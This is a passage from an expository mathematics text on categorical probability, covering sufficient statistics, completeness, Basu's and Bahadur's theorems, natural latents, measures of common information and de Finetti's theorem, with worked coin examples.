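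### Sufficiency and the Fisher–Neyman factorisation

A *statistical model* is an arrow p: Θ → X from parameters to data, and a *statistic* is a deterministic arrow s: X → V. The statistic is sufficient if a single arrow α: V → X reconstructs the data from it, whatever the parameter:

p(x|θ) [v = s(x)] = (s∘p)(v|θ) α(x|v).

Since α does not depend on θ, knowing θ can't help us guess the rest of the data once we know v.

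Suppose we toss a coin twice, and its probability of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The number of heads is sufficient. If there was one head, α returns heads then tails, or tails then heads, with probability 1/2 each, which is correct for all three biases. The first toss alone is not sufficient, because the second toss still depends on the bias.

The arrow α∘s replaces the data with new data that have the same statistic. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, so α∘s is an idempotent. *Sufficient Statistics and Split Idempotents in Discrete Probability Theory* (2022) develops this view through worked examples with discrete distributions. Fritz's account has few such examples.

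The classical Fisher–Neyman theorem identifies sufficient statistics by factorising the probabilities. A statistic s is sufficient exactly when p(x|θ) = g_θ(s(x)) h(x), where h does not involve the parameter. In Fritz's version, s is sufficient exactly when some arrow α satisfies

α∘s∘p = p, and s∘α = id almost surely.

The first condition means that redrawing the data leaves their distribution unchanged for every parameter value. The second means that computing the statistic from the reconstructed data gives the value we started from.

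If s is sufficient, discarding v from the defining equation gives the first condition, and the second holds because s is deterministic. For the converse, we draw v, reconstruct x from it, and compute s(x). The result equals v with certainty, so by relative positivity x and s(x) are independent given v. Replacing s(x) by v then gives the definition of sufficiency. Relative positivity, which Fritz calls strict positivity, holds in FinStoch, BorelStoch, Stoch and Gauss. In FinStoch, the theorem gives the classical factorisation with g_θ(v) = (s∘p)(v|θ) and h(x) = α(x|s(x)). Fritz leaves open whether it also gives the general measure-theoretic version.

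### Completeness and Basu's theorem

An arrow f is *complete* if g∘f = h∘f implies that g and h are almost surely equal on the values f produces. If two operations on the output of f give the same distribution for every input, then they also give the same joint distribution with a copy of that output. In Stoch, statisticians call this condition bounded completeness, which means that if a bounded function of the output has mean 0 for every input, then it is almost surely 0.

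In FinStoch, completeness has a geometric meaning. The distributions on a set with three values form a triangle, and each parameter of a model gives a point in it. The model is complete if the smallest point, line or plane containing all these points meets the triangle in a corner, an edge or the whole triangle. For the two coin tosses, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 heads are:

| Probability of heads on each toss | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads |
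| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The three points do not lie on a line, so the number of heads is complete. If we rule out the fair coin, the other two points lie on a line through the inside of the triangle, and completeness fails. For example, an operation that reports whether there was exactly one head answers yes with probability 0.32 for both remaining biases, and so does an operation that ignores the data and answers yes at random with that probability.

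A statistic is *ancillary* if its distribution doesn't depend on the parameter. By Basu's theorem, if s is a sufficient statistic, s∘p is complete, and a is an ancillary statistic, then s and a are independent for every value of the parameter. To prove it, we reconstruct the data from s and then compute a. Since a is ancillary, the result has the same distribution as if we had ignored s and drawn from a fixed distribution, whatever the parameter. By completeness, these two operations are almost surely equal, so the value of s has no effect on a. The proof works in every Markov category.

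For example, suppose we measure an unknown quantity twice, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The sum of the measurements is sufficient and complete, and the distribution of their difference doesn't depend on the quantity, so the sum and the difference are independent. The coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8 shows why the theorem requires completeness. Whether its two tosses differ is ancillary, but the number of heads determines whether they differ, so the two statistics are not independent.

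### Minimal statistics and Bahadur's theorem

We write t ≤ s if we can compute t from s, meaning t = c∘s almost surely for some arrow c. A sufficient statistic is *minimal* if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. Any two minimal sufficient statistics determine each other.

Bahadur's theorem states that if a model has a minimal sufficient statistic, then every complete sufficient statistic is minimal. Fritz proves it for categories with relative positivity. If s is complete and sufficient, then the minimal statistic has the form c∘s for some c, by minimality.

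1. Since both statistics are sufficient, there are arrows α and β that reconstruct the data from s and from c∘s. Therefore α∘s∘p = p = β∘c∘s∘p.
2. By completeness, α and β∘c are almost surely equal.
3. Computing s after α returns the value we started from, so computing s after β∘c does too. The arrow s∘β therefore recovers s from c∘s, and s is minimal as well.

The converse is false. If the bias can only be 0.2 or 0.8, observing 0, 1 or 2 heads multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 1/16, 1 or 16. These factors all differ, so merging any two values loses information about the bias. The number of heads is therefore minimal, although it is not complete.

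### Treating one observable as the parameter

To apply this to latents, we treat X2 as the parameter and X1 as the data. The model is the conditional p: X2 → X1. A function s of X1 is sufficient if, once we know s(X1), knowing X2 does not help predict the rest of X1. This is the condition for s(X1) to mediate between X1 and X2. If X1 is the past and X2 the future, the notebook entry *Sufficient Statistics* calls this condition predictive sufficiency, because we can predict the future as well from the statistic as from the whole past.

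But a sufficient statistic has to work for every parameter value, while a mediator has to work only under the agents' distribution of X2, which acts as a prior. Suppose we add a trick coin that always lands heads first and tails second to the coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. If the prior gives the trick coin probability 0, the number of heads is still a mediator. It isn't sufficient for all three coins, because when two flips give exactly one head, the head certainly came first for the trick coin but came first with probability 1/2 for the others. The two conditions agree when X2 has finitely many values, all with positive probability.

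Chen (2026), in *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus*, explains that requiring independence under every prior gives only *pairwise* sufficiency, not ordinary sufficiency. Pairwise sufficiency requires a suitable α for each pair of parameter values, but α can differ between pairs. The two notions agree if all the model's distributions have densities with respect to one common measure, but not in general.

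A non-measurable set A of numbers between 0 and 1 gives an example of the difference. The parameter θ is a number in this range, and every set of parameter values counts as an event. The data are θ and a bit that is 1 if θ is in A and 0 otherwise. The statistic keeps θ and drops the bit. For any two parameter values, some measurable rule recovers the correct bit for both from the statistic. No measurable rule works for every parameter value, because it would have to decide membership in A.

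Chen expresses sufficiency using a definition by Patrick Forré, in which conditional independence is asymmetric. X is independent of Y given Z if there is a random function Q from Z to X such that, for every input t of the model,

K(x, y, z|t) = Q(x|z) K(y, z|t).

A statistic is sufficient if, in this sense, the data are independent of the parameter given the statistic. The reverse statement, that the parameter is independent of the data given the statistic, would require us to generate the parameter from the statistic, which makes no sense if the parameter has no distribution. Checking ordinary independence separately for each parameter value doesn't help, because the parameter is then a constant, which is independent of everything, so every statistic would pass.

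Mediation is symmetric because it requires an arrow from the latent to each observable, while sufficiency provides only the arrow α to X1. If a conditional k: X1 → X2 exists, then k∘α is the missing arrow to X2. In Stoch, such a k may not exist. In our earlier example, where X2 had an extra event not measurable in X1, X1 is trivially a sufficient statistic for X2, but X1 does not mediate.

### The smallest function of one observable that mediates

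Among the functions of X1 that mediate, the smallest is the one that returns the prediction for X2:

b(x1) = the distribution of X2 given X1 = x1.

In the crates example, the first label predicts the second crate's letter but not its mark. Labels with the same letter give the same prediction, so b(X1) is equivalent to the letter S.

We can prove this in any category with conditionals, distribution objects and almost-sure compatibility. Let k: X1 → X2 be the conditional of X2 given X1. Then b is its distribution-valued version k♯: X1 → PX2. Sampling from b(X1) generates X2 correctly, and a conditional generates X1 from b(X1), so b(X1) mediates. If s(X1) also mediates, some arrow g generates X2 from s(X1), so k = g∘s almost surely. Almost-sure compatibility then gives k♯ = g♯∘s almost surely, so we can compute b(X1) from s(X1).

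This proof covers BorelStoch. In FinStoch, only finitely many predictions occur, so we can label them with a finite set instead of using PX2. In Gauss, the predictions for different values of x1 differ only in their means, so the smallest statistic is the matrix part of the linear regression of X2 on X1.

Fritz leaves open when every model has a minimal sufficient statistic, but suspects that one could construct it as a colimit, a general way of gluing objects together. The argument above gives an answer for models with a prior. In BorelStoch, it also covers models with finitely many parameters and no prior, because we can give every parameter the same probability.

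Textbooks often identify minimal sufficient statistics by a similar rule that doesn't use a prior. Under this rule, the statistic has the same value for x and y exactly when the likelihoods p(x|θ) and p(y|θ) are proportional, with a factor that doesn't depend on θ. For discrete data, proportional likelihoods lead to the same beliefs about θ under any prior. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) shows that the rule is false in general.

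In their counterexample, we take n ≥ 2 measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ. For each θ, we set the density to 0 at one dataset, chosen so that every possible dataset is used for some θ. This doesn't change any probabilities, but no two datasets now have proportional densities. The rule therefore implies that the full list of measurements is minimal. But the sum of the measurements is sufficient, and we can't recover the full list from it.

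The categorical definition avoids this error because it treats a model as an arrow that gives probabilities, and changing a density at one point doesn't change the arrow. Cavalcante and Patriota instead repair the rule by first showing that the statistic is sufficient, then comparing densities at only countably many parameter values. Their method applies to a large class of well-behaved spaces.

They also refute a criterion by Johann Pfanzagl with an example of four outcomes, whose probabilities are θ/3, 2θ/3, (1 − θ)/3 and 2(1 − θ)/3. The first two likelihoods are proportional, and so are the last two, so the minimal statistic has two values. But Pfanzagl's criterion merges outcomes only if their likelihoods are equal, and since all four differ, it merges none of them.

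### Two bits that agree 90% of the time

The smallest mediator computed from X1 need not be a natural latent. Let X1 be a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1, and let X2 be a copy that is wrong one time in ten. X2 is 0 with probability 0.9 when X1 = 0 and with probability 0.1 when X1 = 1. These probabilities differ, so the minimal statistic of X1 is X1 itself. Likewise, the minimal statistic of X2 is X2, and these two bits disagree one time in ten.

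A natural latent would be the smallest mediator, so it would be equivalent to both the minimal statistic of X1 and the minimal statistic of X2. Those two bits would then have to determine each other. Since neither does, there is no exact natural latent.

This gives a general test for finite variables. James, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2017) note that we can replace either variable by its minimal sufficient statistic for the other without changing their mutual information. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) reduces both variables this way, merging values of each that give the same predictions about the other. A lemma in that paper implies that a natural latent exists exactly when one reduced variable determines the other, and checking one direction is enough. If the reduced X2 determines the reduced X1, then the reduced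 X1 is a function of each observable, and it mediates. Both labels reduce to S in the crate example, while no values merge in the two-bit example.

### Three measures of common information

Information theorists measure what two variables share in at least three ways:

- *Gács–Körner common information* is the entropy of the largest redundant latent, which for finite variables is the cluster of values that can occur together.
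- *Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about the other.
- *Wyner common information* is the smallest value of I(X1, X2; Λ), the information a latent Λ carries about the observables, over all mediators Λ.

Gács–Körner common information is never larger than mutual information, and mutual information is never larger than Wyner common information.

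All four pairs of values of the two bits are possible, so there is only one cluster and the Gács–Körner common information is 0. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability q.

Wyner common information is hard to compute for most pairs, but *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives Wyner's formula for this one:

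1 + h(2a(1 − a)) − 2h(a).

The best mediator here is a fair coin W. Each observable is a copy of W, flipped independently with probability a. The copies disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), which must equal 0.1, so a is about 0.053. The formula gives 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873 bits. Using X1 as the mediator instead gives 1 bit.

The table shows how the measures change as the bits agree less often:

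| | Always agree | Agree 99.5% of the time | Agree 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gács–Körner common information | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 0.955 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Wyner common information | 1 bit | 0.995 bits | 0.873 bits |

Gács–Körner common information drops from 1 to 0 as soon as disagreement becomes possible, however unlikely, while the other two measures change continuously.

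The forum post *two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects these measures to natural latents and states that an exact natural latent exists if and only if all three are equal. By a lemma that Wang and colleagues cite, it is enough that the first two are equal. To see why, let C be the cluster. Since each observable determines C,

I(X1; X2) = H(C) + I(X1; X2|C).

Mutual information therefore equals the Gács–Körner common information H(C) exactly when the last term is 0, meaning that C mediates. By the same lemma, this happens exactly when an exact stochastic natural latent exists. So for finite variables, an exact stochastic natural latent exists only if an exact deterministic one does.

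This condition appeared in information theory before the work on natural latents. *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) calls two variables *perfectly resolvable* when they have an exact natural latent.

For two normal variables with correlation 0.8, the formulas in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) give a mutual information of 0.737 bits and a Wyner common information of 1.585 bits. A third variable that explains the correlation must therefore carry more than twice as much information about the pair as the two variables carry about each other. Their Gács–Körner common information is 0.

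### Generating correlated data in private

Wang and colleagues studied these measures because of a problem in cryptography. Suppose Alice and Bob want to generate X1 and X2 with a given joint distribution by exchanging messages. Both follow the agreed procedure, but neither should learn more about the other's output than their own output reveals. With only ordinary, error-free messages, they can do this if and only if the mutual information of X1 and X2 equals their Wyner common information, which is also the condition for a natural latent to exist.

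For the crates, Alice and Bob can publicly toss a coin to choose the letter, and then each can privately add a mark. For the two bits, they could publicly toss W and then privately make noisy copies, but this reveals too much, because W predicts Bob's bit correctly about 95% of the time, while Alice's own bit predicts it correctly 90% of the time.

The amount they reveal is also the amount by which W fails to be a stochastic natural latent. The forum post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that for any mediator Λ becomes

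I(Λ; X1|X2) + I(Λ; X2|X1) = I(X1, X2; Λ) − I(X1; X2).

The left side is what each observable adds to our knowledge of Λ once we know the other. For any mediator, the right side is at least the Wyner common information minus the mutual information, which is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits here. W reaches this minimum. With X1 as the mediator, the right side is 0.469 bits, which is Bob's remaining uncertainty about Alice's bit.

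### What Bahadur's theorem leaves out

Natural latents satisfy the conditions of Bahadur's theorem. Suppose every value of X2 has positive probability and R is redundant, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2). If we generate X1 from X2 and then compute R, we always get f2(X2). The arrow from X2 to R is therefore deterministic, and Fritz proves that every deterministic arrow is complete. A natural latent is thus a complete sufficient statistic of X1 for X2. By Basu's theorem, the latent is independent of anything we can compute from X1 that is independent of X2. In the crates example, the letter S is therefore independent of the mark N1.

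But a complete sufficient statistic need not be a natural latent, which must meet the stronger condition that X2 determines it. In the example of the two bits, X1 is sufficient for X2. It is also complete, because the two distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) lie on a line that contains every distribution of a bit. But X2 does not determine X1, so X1 is not a natural latent.

Bahadur's theorem also has a weaker conclusion than Alice needs. It assumes that a minimal statistic exists, and its order compares only statistics, which are functions of the data. Bob's latent need not be a function of either observable. For example, the coin W is not, and it doesn't determine X1, even though X1 is the smallest mediator computable from the first observable. The theorem that natural latents are minimal among all mediators covers latents such as W, without assuming that a minimal statistic exists.

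The two bits have no smallest mediator, meaning one that we can compute from every other mediator. X1 and X2 both mediate, but only constants can be computed both from X1 alone and from X2 alone, and constants don't mediate. W uses the fewest bits of any mediator, but we can't compute it from every other one.

### Models that change with the experiment

Fritz's theorems concern one model at a time, while later work treats models as objects to compare. *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* (2023) defines a category of statistical models inside any causal, representable Markov category. In BorelStoch, a model is isomorphic in this category to its set of distributions if that set is measurable, so the names of the parameters make no difference.

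*Statistical models as natural transformations* (Vaccarino, 2026) addresses an objection by Peter McCullagh. The usual definition of a statistical model doesn't specify how its distributions must change when the experimental design changes, so it can't require a parameter to keep its meaning from one design to another. Tue Tjur gave the example of the average height of a regression line α + βx over the sampled values of x. This average depends on which values we sampled, so removing some of them changes the supposed parameter.

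In McCullagh's definition, a model has a family of distributions for each design, and these families must be compatible with every change of design. In category theory, such a model is a natural transformation. McCullagh worked with ordinary sets and functions, which can't express conditioning or sufficiency. Vaccarino proves that if the distributions depend measurably on the parameter, these models are the same as natural transformations between functors into Stoch, where both can be defined.

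For latents, the corresponding question is whether Alice's concept keeps its meaning when the agents add or drop an observable. Vaccarino answers a related question about priors. A prior that stays consistent when we merge two experimental groups into one must give probability 1 to the groups having equal parameters. This is usually too strong, so Vaccarino requires consistency only for some changes of design. Consistency when we drop groups is the condition that Kolmogorov products use to combine finite distributions into an infinite one. If we also require consistency when we relabel the groups, their parameters must be exchangeable, meaning that permuting them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

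## De Finetti's theorem and the latent behind repeated observations

Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias again and again. The tosses aren't independent for us, because each result is evidence about the bias, but they are exchangeable, meaning that permuting finitely many of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, if Alice and Bob agree that an infinite sequence of observations is exchangeable, both can explain it with a latent given which the observations are independent and identically distributed.

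### The coin of unknown bias

Suppose the coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Two heads in a row then have probability ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.34, whereas the probability would be 0.25 if the tosses were independent. Heads then tails has probability 0.16, and so does tails then heads. The probability of a longer sequence of a given length also depends only on how many heads it contains.

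For observations in a standard Borel space X, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a distribution μ on PX, the space of distributions on X, such that for all n and all events S1, …, Sn

P(X1 ∈ S1, …, Xn ∈ Sn) = ∫ q(S1) ⋯ q(Sn) μ(dq).

So we can produce the sequence by drawing a distribution q from μ and then sampling from q repeatedly. We call μ the *mixing distribution*. For the coin, it gives probability ½ to each bias. If μ is concentrated on a single q, the observations are independent. If every q drawn from μ has only one possible outcome, the observations are all equal.

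Every such mixture is easily shown to be exchangeable, but it is harder to prove the converse, that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture. Bruno de Finetti wanted this result because he regarded probabilities as degrees of belief and doubted that a coin has an objective chance of landing heads. Someone who shares this doubt can still reason as if the coin had a fixed, unknown bias, as long as they consider the order of the tosses irrelevant.

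### A proof through the tail

Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021), in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*, prove the theorem in any Markov category with conditionals, countable Kolmogorov products, and distribution objects that satisfy almost-sure compatibility. With samp for the sampling arrow from PX to X, the conclusion is that every exchangeable state has the form

```
   X1      X2      X3
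   |       |       |
 [samp]  [samp]  [samp]   ...
   |       |       |
   +-------•-------+----- ...
           |
          [μ]
```

The main idea is to predict one observation from all the later ones. Let p be the joint state of the sequence.

1. *Dropping observations changes nothing.* If we keep any infinite selection of the observations, the new sequence also has distribution p. By the definition of a Kolmogorov product, we only need to check finitely many positions at a time, and a finite permutation can move any finite group of positions to any other. The same is true when we also observe another variable, provided that permuting the sequence leaves its joint distribution with that variable unchanged.
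2. *The prediction ignores order.* Let t be the conditional that predicts X1 from X2, X3, and so on, which the proof calls the tail conditional. If we permute the later observations before applying t, we get another conditional of the same state, so the two are almost surely equal.
3. *The prediction ignores any single observation.* Let L = t♯(X1, X2, …) be the prediction itself, treated as a value in PX. By almost-sure compatibility, L doesn't depend on the order of the observations either, so permuting them leaves their joint distribution with L unchanged. By step 1, so does dropping the first one. The prediction from the full sequence always equals L, so the prediction from the shortened sequence does too.
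4. *The observations separate.* We can generate X1 by applying t to (X2, X3, …), or, by step 3, to (X3, X4, …). We can generate X2 by applying t to (X3, X4, …) as well, so X1 and X2 are independent given the observations after them. Repeating this argument separates any finite number of observations.

The arrow t♯ is deterministic, so we can compute L once, copy it, and sample from each copy instead of applying t separately for each observation. The distribution of L is μ. For the coin, L is 0.2 or 0.8, and a long run of tosses with about 80% heads gives L = 0.8.

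The proof also covers sequences whose distribution depends on an input, such as the machine that made the coin. In BorelStoch, if p depends measurably on the input, we can choose a μ that does too. Fritz and his co-authors knew of no earlier statement of this version.

### The Cauchy–Schwarz axiom

Only step 3 uses distribution objects. It needs a deterministic arrow because if we sampled two outcomes from the same prediction, they could differ even though the prediction hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues avoid distribution objects by comparing pairs of samples. Their *Cauchy–Schwarz axiom* concerns two arrows f and g from X to Y and a state p on X. If

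Σ_x p(x) f(y|x) f(y′|x) = Σ_x p(x) f(y|x) g(y′|x) = Σ_x p(x) g(y|x) g(y′|x)

for all y and y′, then f and g are almost surely equal. In words, we draw a hidden x and generate two outputs from it. If it makes no difference whether we use f twice, f and g once each, or g twice, then f and g agree on almost every x. The full axiom also allows p to have an input.

To prove the axiom in Stoch, we take any event D and consider the probability that both outputs lie in D. The three probabilities are equal, so

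∫ (f(D|x) − g(D|x))² p(dx) = 0,

and a non-negative function with integral 0 is 0 almost everywhere. With negative probabilities the axiom fails, because the differences at two values of x can cancel if one has weight 1 and the other −1.

In step 3, f is the prediction t from the full sequence, and g is t applied after dropping the first observation. Let Y be a sample from t(X1, X2, …). Since t does not depend on the order of the observations, permuting them leaves their joint distribution with Y unchanged. By step 1, dropping X1 also leaves it unchanged. One sample from f and one from g therefore have the same joint distribution as two samples from f. Two samples from g also have this joint distribution, because the sequence without X1 still has distribution p. By the axiom, f and g are almost surely equal.

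With this change, the theorem needs conditionals, countable Kolmogorov products and the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom. It states that any finite group of observations is independent given all the later ones. No object of distributions appears, so the later observations serve as the latent.

### Is the mixing distribution unique?

In classical probability, p determines μ. In 2021, Fritz and colleagues couldn't derive this from their axioms. *Probability monads with submonads of deterministic states* (Moss and Perrone, 2022) identifies the missing condition, which is that repeated sampling distinguishes any two arrows f and g into PX. That is, if f and g have the same joint distribution of n samples for every n, then f = g. A category is *observationally representable* if it has distribution objects that satisfy this condition.

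One sample is not enough to determine the distribution of a coin's bias. A fair coin and a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both land heads on the first toss with probability 1/2. But the results of two tosses always match for the second coin and match only half the time for the fair one. In general, the probability that the first n tosses are all heads is the average of bⁿ over the possible biases b, and these averages for all n determine the distribution of the bias. Moss and Perrone prove a similar result for every measurable space, so Stoch and BorelStoch are observationally representable.

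If countable Kolmogorov products exist, the condition holds exactly when different mixing distributions always give different infinite sequences. Adding it to the axioms of the 2021 theorem therefore makes μ unique. It can also replace the axiom of almost-sure compatibility, because *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* shows that the condition implies that axiom. The same paper proves that the condition holds for compact Hausdorff spaces with continuous random functions.

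The condition fails in SetMulti, the category whose arrows record only which outputs are possible. A "distribution" on X there is a nonempty set of allowed outcomes. Suppose X is infinite, and compare a latent that can be any nonempty subset of X with one that can be any finite nonempty subset. The outcomes in any finite list form a finite set, so every such list is possible under both latents, and the latents can't be distinguished by any finite number of samples. The condition holds when X is finite.

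### A unique distribution and a unique value

Even if μ is unique, two agents' latents may take different values on the same occasion. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical models, in which the coin's bias is 0.2 or 0.8, and observe only one toss. Gluing their models with the conditional product gives latents that sometimes disagree, as with the hints about the first crate's mark. It would help make Alice's latent a function of Bob's if the observations determined the value of Alice's latent.

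An infinite sequence does determine it. We can derive this by combining two published results:

1. Chen and colleagues prove de Finetti's theorem with an additional variable Y. If permuting the observations leaves their joint distribution with Y unchanged, then any finite group of observations is independent of Y given the later observations.
2. *Absolute continuity* also proves that if repeated sampling distinguishes arrows into PX, it still does so when the arrows have a second output.

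Suppose Alice's latent A takes values in PX and generates the observations by repeated sampling. Let L be the prediction computed from the observations with the tail conditional. By the first result, with Y = A, repeated samples from L have the same joint distribution with A as repeated samples from A. By the second result, the pairs (L, A) and (A, A) then have the same distribution, so L and A are almost surely equal. Alice's latent is therefore almost surely a function of the observations. The argument uses conditionals, countable Kolmogorov products, observational representability and the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom.

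The function t♯ in this argument depends on the prior. The limiting frequency, which returns the long-run proportion of observations with each value, is a single function that works for every prior.

### The latent as a limiting frequency

Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability*, introduce limiting frequencies through an arrow from infinite sequences to single observations. This *empirical sampling* arrow takes a sequence and returns a random value, choosing each value with its limiting frequency. For a sequence with 80% heads in the long run, it returns heads with probability 0.8. It must satisfy two axioms:

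- *Permutation invariance*: permuting finitely many entries of the sequence doesn't change the output's distribution.
- *Empirical adequacy*: if we replace an exchangeable sequence by infinitely many fresh samples from its limiting frequencies, its distribution stays the same, even jointly with another variable.

Some sequences have no limiting frequencies. If we alternate blocks of 0s and 1s, each as long as everything before it, the proportion of 1s never settles down. In an infinite space, limiting frequencies can exist but fail to add up to 1. For example, every number in the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has limiting frequency 0. The arrow therefore has to be partial, meaning undefined for some sequences, and the proofs use a version of Markov categories that allows partial arrows.

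For real numbers, Fritz and his co-authors use the proportion of entries that are at most r, and require it to converge uniformly in r. This excludes the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, even though the proportion converges for each r. A different choice of domain gives another valid arrow, so the axioms don't determine a unique one. In each case, an infinite exchangeable sequence lies in the domain with probability 1.

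These axioms imply that distribution objects exist. Resampling a sequence from its limiting frequencies twice has the same effect as doing it once. If we split this operation into computing the frequencies and sampling from them, the intermediate object is PX. The proof needs no conditionals, but it assumes positivity, countable Kolmogorov products and two technical conditions. It also shows that if we draw infinitely many samples from any q in PX, their limiting frequencies give back q.

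The same axioms give a version of de Finetti's theorem in which the mixing distribution exists and is unique. But, as Fritz and colleagues point out, empirical adequacy already assumes that the observations are conditionally independent, which the earlier proofs derive from exchangeability. The new proof instead shows that PX exists and that every exchangeable sequence comes from a unique arrow into it.

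| Version | Main assumptions | Latent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fritz and colleagues, 2021 | conditionals, countable Kolmogorov products, distribution objects with almost-sure compatibility | a value in PX |
| The same, with the condition of Moss and Perrone | as above, and repeated sampling distinguishes arrows into PX | a value in PX with a unique distribution |
| Chen and colleagues | conditionals, countable Kolmogorov products, Cauchy–Schwarz | the later observations |
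| Fritz and colleagues, 2026 | positivity, countable Kolmogorov products, empirical sampling | a value in PX that we can compute from the data |

### From mixtures back to distribution objects

Fritz and his co-authors also prove a converse. Suppose that for each X there is an object Q with an arrow ℓ: Q → X, and that every exchangeable arrow into the infinite product of copies of X comes from exactly one arrow into Q by copying its output and applying ℓ to each copy. If this also holds when the exchangeable arrow has a second output, then Q is a distribution object for X.

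If we run any random function f: A → X infinitely many times on copies of the same input, the outputs are exchangeable, so they come from a unique arrow h: A → Q. We must show that h is deterministic. We can produce the odd-numbered and even-numbered outputs by running h once and copying its result, or by running h separately for each half. Both methods give the same joint distribution of outputs, because the runs of f are independent given the input. By uniqueness, running h once and copying the result is therefore the same as running h twice on the same input, which is the definition of a deterministic arrow.

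*Converse to de Finetti's theorem* (Rischel, 2025) gives a shorter argument for positive Markov categories. Q is the most general object that has its own copying operation and an arrow to X. In a positive category, the arrows that respect copying are exactly the deterministic arrows, so Q satisfies the definition of a distribution object. Fritz replied that this formulation was new to him but the result was not, and that a quantum version also existed.

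### An exact natural latent

To apply these results to natural latents, we have to group the observations into two observables. Let the first observable be all the odd-numbered tosses, (X1, X3, …), and the second all the even-numbered ones, (X2, X4, …). In BorelStoch, the limiting frequency L is an exact natural latent between them:

- L is a mediator, because all the tosses are independent given L, and hence so are the two halves.
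- L is redundant, because by the strong law of large numbers the frequency of heads in each half converges to L with probability 1.

If Bob's latent explains the dependence between the halves, it must determine L, by the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent. Bob might describe the coin's shape and how it is thrown without ever mentioning a bias. If this description makes the two halves independent, it fixes the long-run frequency of heads. Bob's latent need not make the individual tosses independent. For example, it could be the full list of odd-numbered tosses.

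With finitely many tosses, the bias is only an approximate natural latent. The two batches of 500 die rolls from earlier have no exact natural latent because any results in one batch can occur with any results in the other. That reason doesn't apply to infinite sequences. If the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, for example, the odd-numbered tosses never come up 20% heads while the even-numbered tosses come up 80% heads.

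Both halves must be infinite. If one observable is X1 and the other is all the later tosses, L still mediates between them, but it can't be determined from a single toss. Since both values of X1 can occur with almost any continuation, no other latent is natural either.

The result also follows from the axioms of the 2021 theorem, with L as the prediction from the tail conditional. The theorem itself gives mediation, because sampling infinitely often from L produces the two halves separately from copies of L. Redundancy uses step 3 of the proof. Permuting the observations leaves their joint distribution with L unchanged, so by step 1 we can keep only the odd-numbered ones. The prediction from the odd half therefore always equals L, and the same argument works for the even half. We need observational representability and empirical sampling only to identify L with the limiting frequency.

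Without distribution objects, the axioms of Chen et al. still give a latent. We can draw an infinite sequence Λ from p and generate the observations by applying the tail conditional to copies of Λ. In the coin example, Λ is like a record of other tosses of the same coin. It mediates between the halves, but it isn't redundant, because neither half determines the individual tosses in Λ. However, Λ and the observations together form one exchangeable sequence, so given either half, Λ is independent of the other. Λ is therefore a stochastic natural latent, and any mediator Bob chooses can generate a noisy version of it.

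### Two draws from an urn

The theorem can fail for finite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked 0 and one marked 1, and we draw both without replacement. The results are (0, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability ½, so the pair is exchangeable. But it is not a mixture of independent, identically distributed draws. If we first chose a probability b of drawing a 1 and then drew twice independently, the probability of two 1s would be the average of b². We never draw two 1s from the urn, so this average would have to be 0. Then b would always be 0, and we would never draw a 1.

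Still, X1 is an exact natural latent. It mediates trivially, and we can compute it from the second draw because X1 = 1 − X2. So a natural latent can exist even when de Finetti's theorem doesn't provide one. De Finetti's latent must generate every observation with the same arrow, whereas a mediator can use a different arrow for each observable. Here, one arrow returns X1 and the other returns 1 − X1.

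The pair can't be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence. Among any three bits, at least two are equal, so in an exchangeable sequence of three bits, any given pair matches with probability at least 1/3, but this pair never matches. The proof of de Finetti's theorem fails at step 1, which relies on having infinitely many later draws to replace the ones we drop. If we allow negative weights, the pair is a mixture, with weight 2 on two tosses of a fair coin, −½ on two 0s and −½ on two 1s. The probability of two 0s is then 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, as required.

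### Several latents in one table

Observations often have causes that they share with only some of the other observations. Chen and his co-authors illustrate this with a chess tournament between infinitely many Americans and infinitely many Europeans. Each American plays each European once, and we record the results in a table with a row for each American and a column for each European. If we know nothing about individual players, permuting finitely many rows or finitely many columns doesn't change the table's distribution.

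By the Aldous–Hoover theorem, we can then generate the table from four kinds of latent. For real-valued entries, its usual form is

X_ij = k(α, ξ_i, η_j, ζ_ij),

where k is a single function and all the latents are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The equation means that both sides have the same joint distribution.

| Latent | Example | Games it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
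| α | the location or the weather | all |
| ξ_i | the strength of American i | those of American i |
| η_j | the strength of European j | those of European j |
| ζ_ij | a blunder in one game | one |

The categorical proof uses de Finetti's theorem several times. We choose a number n and look at the games between the first n Americans and the first n Europeans. The tail of a row consists of that American's games against all later Europeans, the tail of a column is defined in the same way, and the tail of the table consists of the games between later players only. Chen and colleagues prove three independence results:

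- Given all these tails, the n² games are independent.
- To predict one game, we need only three of the tails: those of the American's row, the European's column and the whole table.
- Given the tail of the table, the tails of the rows and columns are all independent.

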